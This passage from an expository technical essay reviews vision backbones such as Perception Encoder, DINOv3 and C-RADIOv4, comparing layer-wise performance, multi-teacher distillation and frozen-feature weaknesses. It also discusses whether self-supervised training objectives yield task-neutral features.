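In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's other large vision backbone on images with captions. Training adjusts the model so that its summary of each image matches that image's caption better than the other captions in the batch. The captions provide supervision, but not labels for tasks such as depth estimation or tracking.

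Bolya and colleagues froze the largest version, which has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers, and tested its layers on each task. Layer 32 worked best for tracking objects through a video, about layer 40 for detection and depth estimation, and layer 47 for answering questions about images. Performance on most tasks then dropped sharply towards the last layer.

They traced the peak in tracking to a change in how the patches exchange information. Up to layer 32, each patch mainly draws on its neighbours. From layer 33, all patches draw on a few background patches that by then hold information about the whole image. Tracking matches local features directly, without a trained head, so it can't use that global information. Tasks that depend more on meaning, or have larger heads, benefit from the later layers.

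Bolya and colleagues also connected a language model to three different layers. The backbone was not frozen in these runs, which may have reduced the differences between layers. Each column averages several tests, and captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Layer | Reading documents and charts | Captioning | Questions about images | Questions about video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
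| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

Captioning, the task closest to the original training, did best from the last layer, but reading did far worse there. With frozen weights, a later layer can't contain information about the image that an earlier one lacks, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. If a task does better from a later layer, the layers in between must have made the information easier for the head to use. If it does worse, they may have removed the information or made it harder to use.

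For these four groups of tasks, layer 47 scores at most one point below the best layer. But tracking is best 15 layers earlier, so the network has useful features for many tasks, but no single layer has the best features for all of them. In DINOv3, depth, tracking and matching points between views also peaked early, around layer 32 of 40, though the last layer was only slightly worse. DINOv3's patch-level loss and Gram anchoring probably preserve local information near the output, so the spread across layers depends on how the backbone was trained.

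Bolya and colleagues also came close to running the cleanest version of the frozen-backbone test. They fine-tuned a copy of the encoder through a language model on 70 million examples, then froze both the copy and the original and attached the same new language model to each. Average scores for reading documents and charts rose from 60.8 with the original to 72.4 with the copy, and those for answering questions about images rose from 73.3 to 78.1. The original used its best intermediate layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

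Some of the gap probably comes from the extra data, which included many documents and charts. But the copy also improved at locating objects described in words, from 66.6 to 71.3, although the extra data contained no examples of that task. Fine-tuning seems to have made the encoder's existing features easier to use. The team fine-tuned another copy for spatial tasks such as detection and depth, so even here the best results came from two specialised backbones.

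### One student, three teachers

Another way to get broad features is to train one backbone to reproduce the features of several others. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest numbered version of RADIO, a student model trained in this way from three teachers. SigLIP2 learned to match images with captions, DINOv3 learned from images alone, and SAM3 outlines the objects that a text query names. A small head for each teacher converts the student's features into that teacher's, and all three losses update the backbone. This is ordinary multitask training with the teachers' features in place of labels.

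One teacher can dominate because the teachers' features differ in spread. The angles between DINOv3's summaries and their average direction have a mean square of 2.186, compared with 0.694 for SigLIP2. If the student's error were a tenth of each teacher's typical angle, the old cosine-based loss would be about three times as large for DINOv3 as for SigLIP2, and training would favour DINOv3. The new loss divides the squared angle by the teacher's mean square, so the loss is 0.01 for both. Balancing the losses resembles tuning the task weights, and the report describes no gradient surgery.

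The teachers also produce artefacts at fixed positions in the image, such as noise along the borders. Ranzinger and colleagues randomly shift each teacher's crop relative to the student's, so the student can't predict where the artefacts will fall and is less likely to copy them.

An early RADIO model learned from two teachers at low resolution and from a third at high resolution. As a result, it produced different kinds of features depending on image size and behaved inconsistently when users resized their images. Training with all the teachers at both resolutions solved the problem.

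The larger C-RADIOv4 model has 631 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as DINOv3. The table compares the C-RADIOv4 model with the teacher that specialises in each task.

| Test | C-RADIOv4 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification by matching class names | 83.09 | 84.75 (SigLIP2) |
| Segmentation on ADE20k with a linear head | 55.20 | 55.9 (DINOv3) |
| Matching points between views of an object | 63.44 | 64.4 (DINOv3) |
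| Outlining objects named in text | 44.7 | 54.1 (SAM3) |

A single backbone can therefore reproduce most of what two very different objectives produced. It did much worse as a replacement for SAM3's encoder, although the gap was small on one set of mostly natural images (45.9 against 47.3) and large for sports equipment (46.5 against 65.5). The report has no student of the same size trained on SAM3 alone, so its results can't show whether the other two teachers caused this gap.

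Other designs separate the teachers more. *GRAFT* (2026) describes earlier models that give each teacher a larger transformer head or its own path for adapting the features. *GRAFT* itself lets developers add new teachers to a finished backbone.

*RADIO1D* (2026) provides direct evidence that a single later objective can change the features of such a backbone when it is unfrozen and nothing constrains them. It compares C-RADIOv4's features before and after fine-tuning inside a model that handles images and text. The features resembled DINOv3's before fine-tuning, but afterwards they resembled SigLIP2's and looked noisier and more scattered. This fits the finding in *VersaViT* that training on questions and captions degraded the features that depth estimation needs.

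### Where frozen features fail

Reading text in images is DINOv3's clearest weakness. With a frozen backbone, it recognised 87.5 per cent of traffic signs, compared with 94.8 per cent for Perception Encoder. On one set of logos, the figures were 86.3 and 99.0 per cent. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to the lack of text in training, which makes it hard to learn what letter shapes mean. DINOv3 beat Perception Encoder on one of the six datasets tested, a collection of shop products, by 94.7 to 93.1 per cent.

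DINOv3 is also weak on motion. On videos in which the movement defines the action, it scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised model trained on video. DINOv3 processes each frame separately, so the head has to infer all the movement. On videos where recognising the objects is usually enough to identify the action, DINOv3 scored higher, with 87.8 per cent against 83.3 per cent.

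Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 6.7-billion-parameter model in nearly the same way on 493 million satellite images, which separates the effect of the training data from that of the objective. The Instagram model's error in estimating the height of trees in France was about 7 per cent larger than the satellite model's, but it did slightly better on average at classifying and segmenting satellite images. The Instagram model also beat fine-tuned networks designed for satellite data, by 81.6 to 79.9 per cent in classification and 75.9 to 72.8 per cent in segmentation. Instagram presumably contains few satellite images, so this is some of the best evidence that the features work well on images unlike those used in training.

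### Is any training objective neutral?

The main argument against calling such features neutral is that self-supervised training optimizes its own objective. It rewards the network for giving the same output for altered copies of an image, called augmentations, and the choice of alterations determines which differences the network can ignore. If the output is exactly the same for a photograph and its mirror image, no head can use it to tell whether an arrow points left or right. Similarly, a head can't use colour to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one if the output is the same whatever the colours.

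Training imposes this only approximately, and DINOv3 imposes it on the output of the training heads, so the backbone below can keep information that a head discards. The drop in performance over Perception Encoder's last layers suggests that much of the specialisation happens near the output, so users can avoid it by choosing an earlier layer.

Perception Encoder also tests one augmentation. Its training mirrored images at random, which many researchers expected to make a network worse at reading text. Yet it matched images containing text with their captions as well as SigLIP2 did, at 78.8 per cent. With all the test images mirrored, its score fell by only 0.1 points, while SigLIP2's fell by 1.9. So this augmentation did not erase the text. But a network that reads ordinary and mirrored text equally well may still be unable to tell them apart. The test didn't measure this ability, which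 is what the network should lose if the objection is right.

The choice of training data also favours some tasks. In a shorter training run, a model identified 70.1 per cent of species in a collection of plants and animals when trained on uncurated Instagram images, and 86.0 per cent when trained on images chosen for their similarity to the seed datasets. Siméoni and colleagues say this selection covers concepts relevant to later tasks, and that adding public datasets helped them optimise performance. They also noticed the loss of local detail from falling segmentation scores, and corrected it using a checkpoint chosen for its good local features. Segmentation results therefore influenced the backbone's design, even though no gradient from a labelled segmentation task reached it. This weakens the paper's claim that its features are "not biased toward any specific supervision or task".

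Defenders of goal-neutral features can accept all of this. Their claim requires features that serve many objectives without favouring any of them, and training on a different objective can produce such features. Complete neutrality is also too strict a standard, because a layer that discards any information will fail at some task that depends on it, and a layer that keeps everything may be no more useful than the original pixels. On this view, features should be judged by how many tasks a small head can do well with them.

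This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim depend on which tasks researchers test. Depth, segmentation and classification all concern objects and surfaces, and the developers of these backbones used such tasks to judge their progress. Good results on them are weaker evidence of breadth than good results on tasks nobody had in mind during development. Work with satellite images may have been such a task for the Instagram model.

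A fairer experiment would train several backbones of the same size on the same images with different augmentations. One might be trained with mirrored images, another with altered colours, and a third with neither. Other researchers would then choose the tasks, including some that depend on what the augmentations alter, such as telling a mirrored photograph from an original or naming the colour of a car. Each task would use the same small head on every frozen backbone, a fine-tuned copy of each, and an untrained backbone.

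If each backbone failed mainly at the tasks its own augmentations made irrelevant, the objection would be right that the training goal decides what the features are good for. If the gaps to the fine-tuned copies were small for nearly all tasks and similar across backbones, the features would be broad in the sense the reply requires. If the failures disappeared when the heads used an earlier layer, the backbone would still hold broad features, and the training goal would have narrowed only its output.
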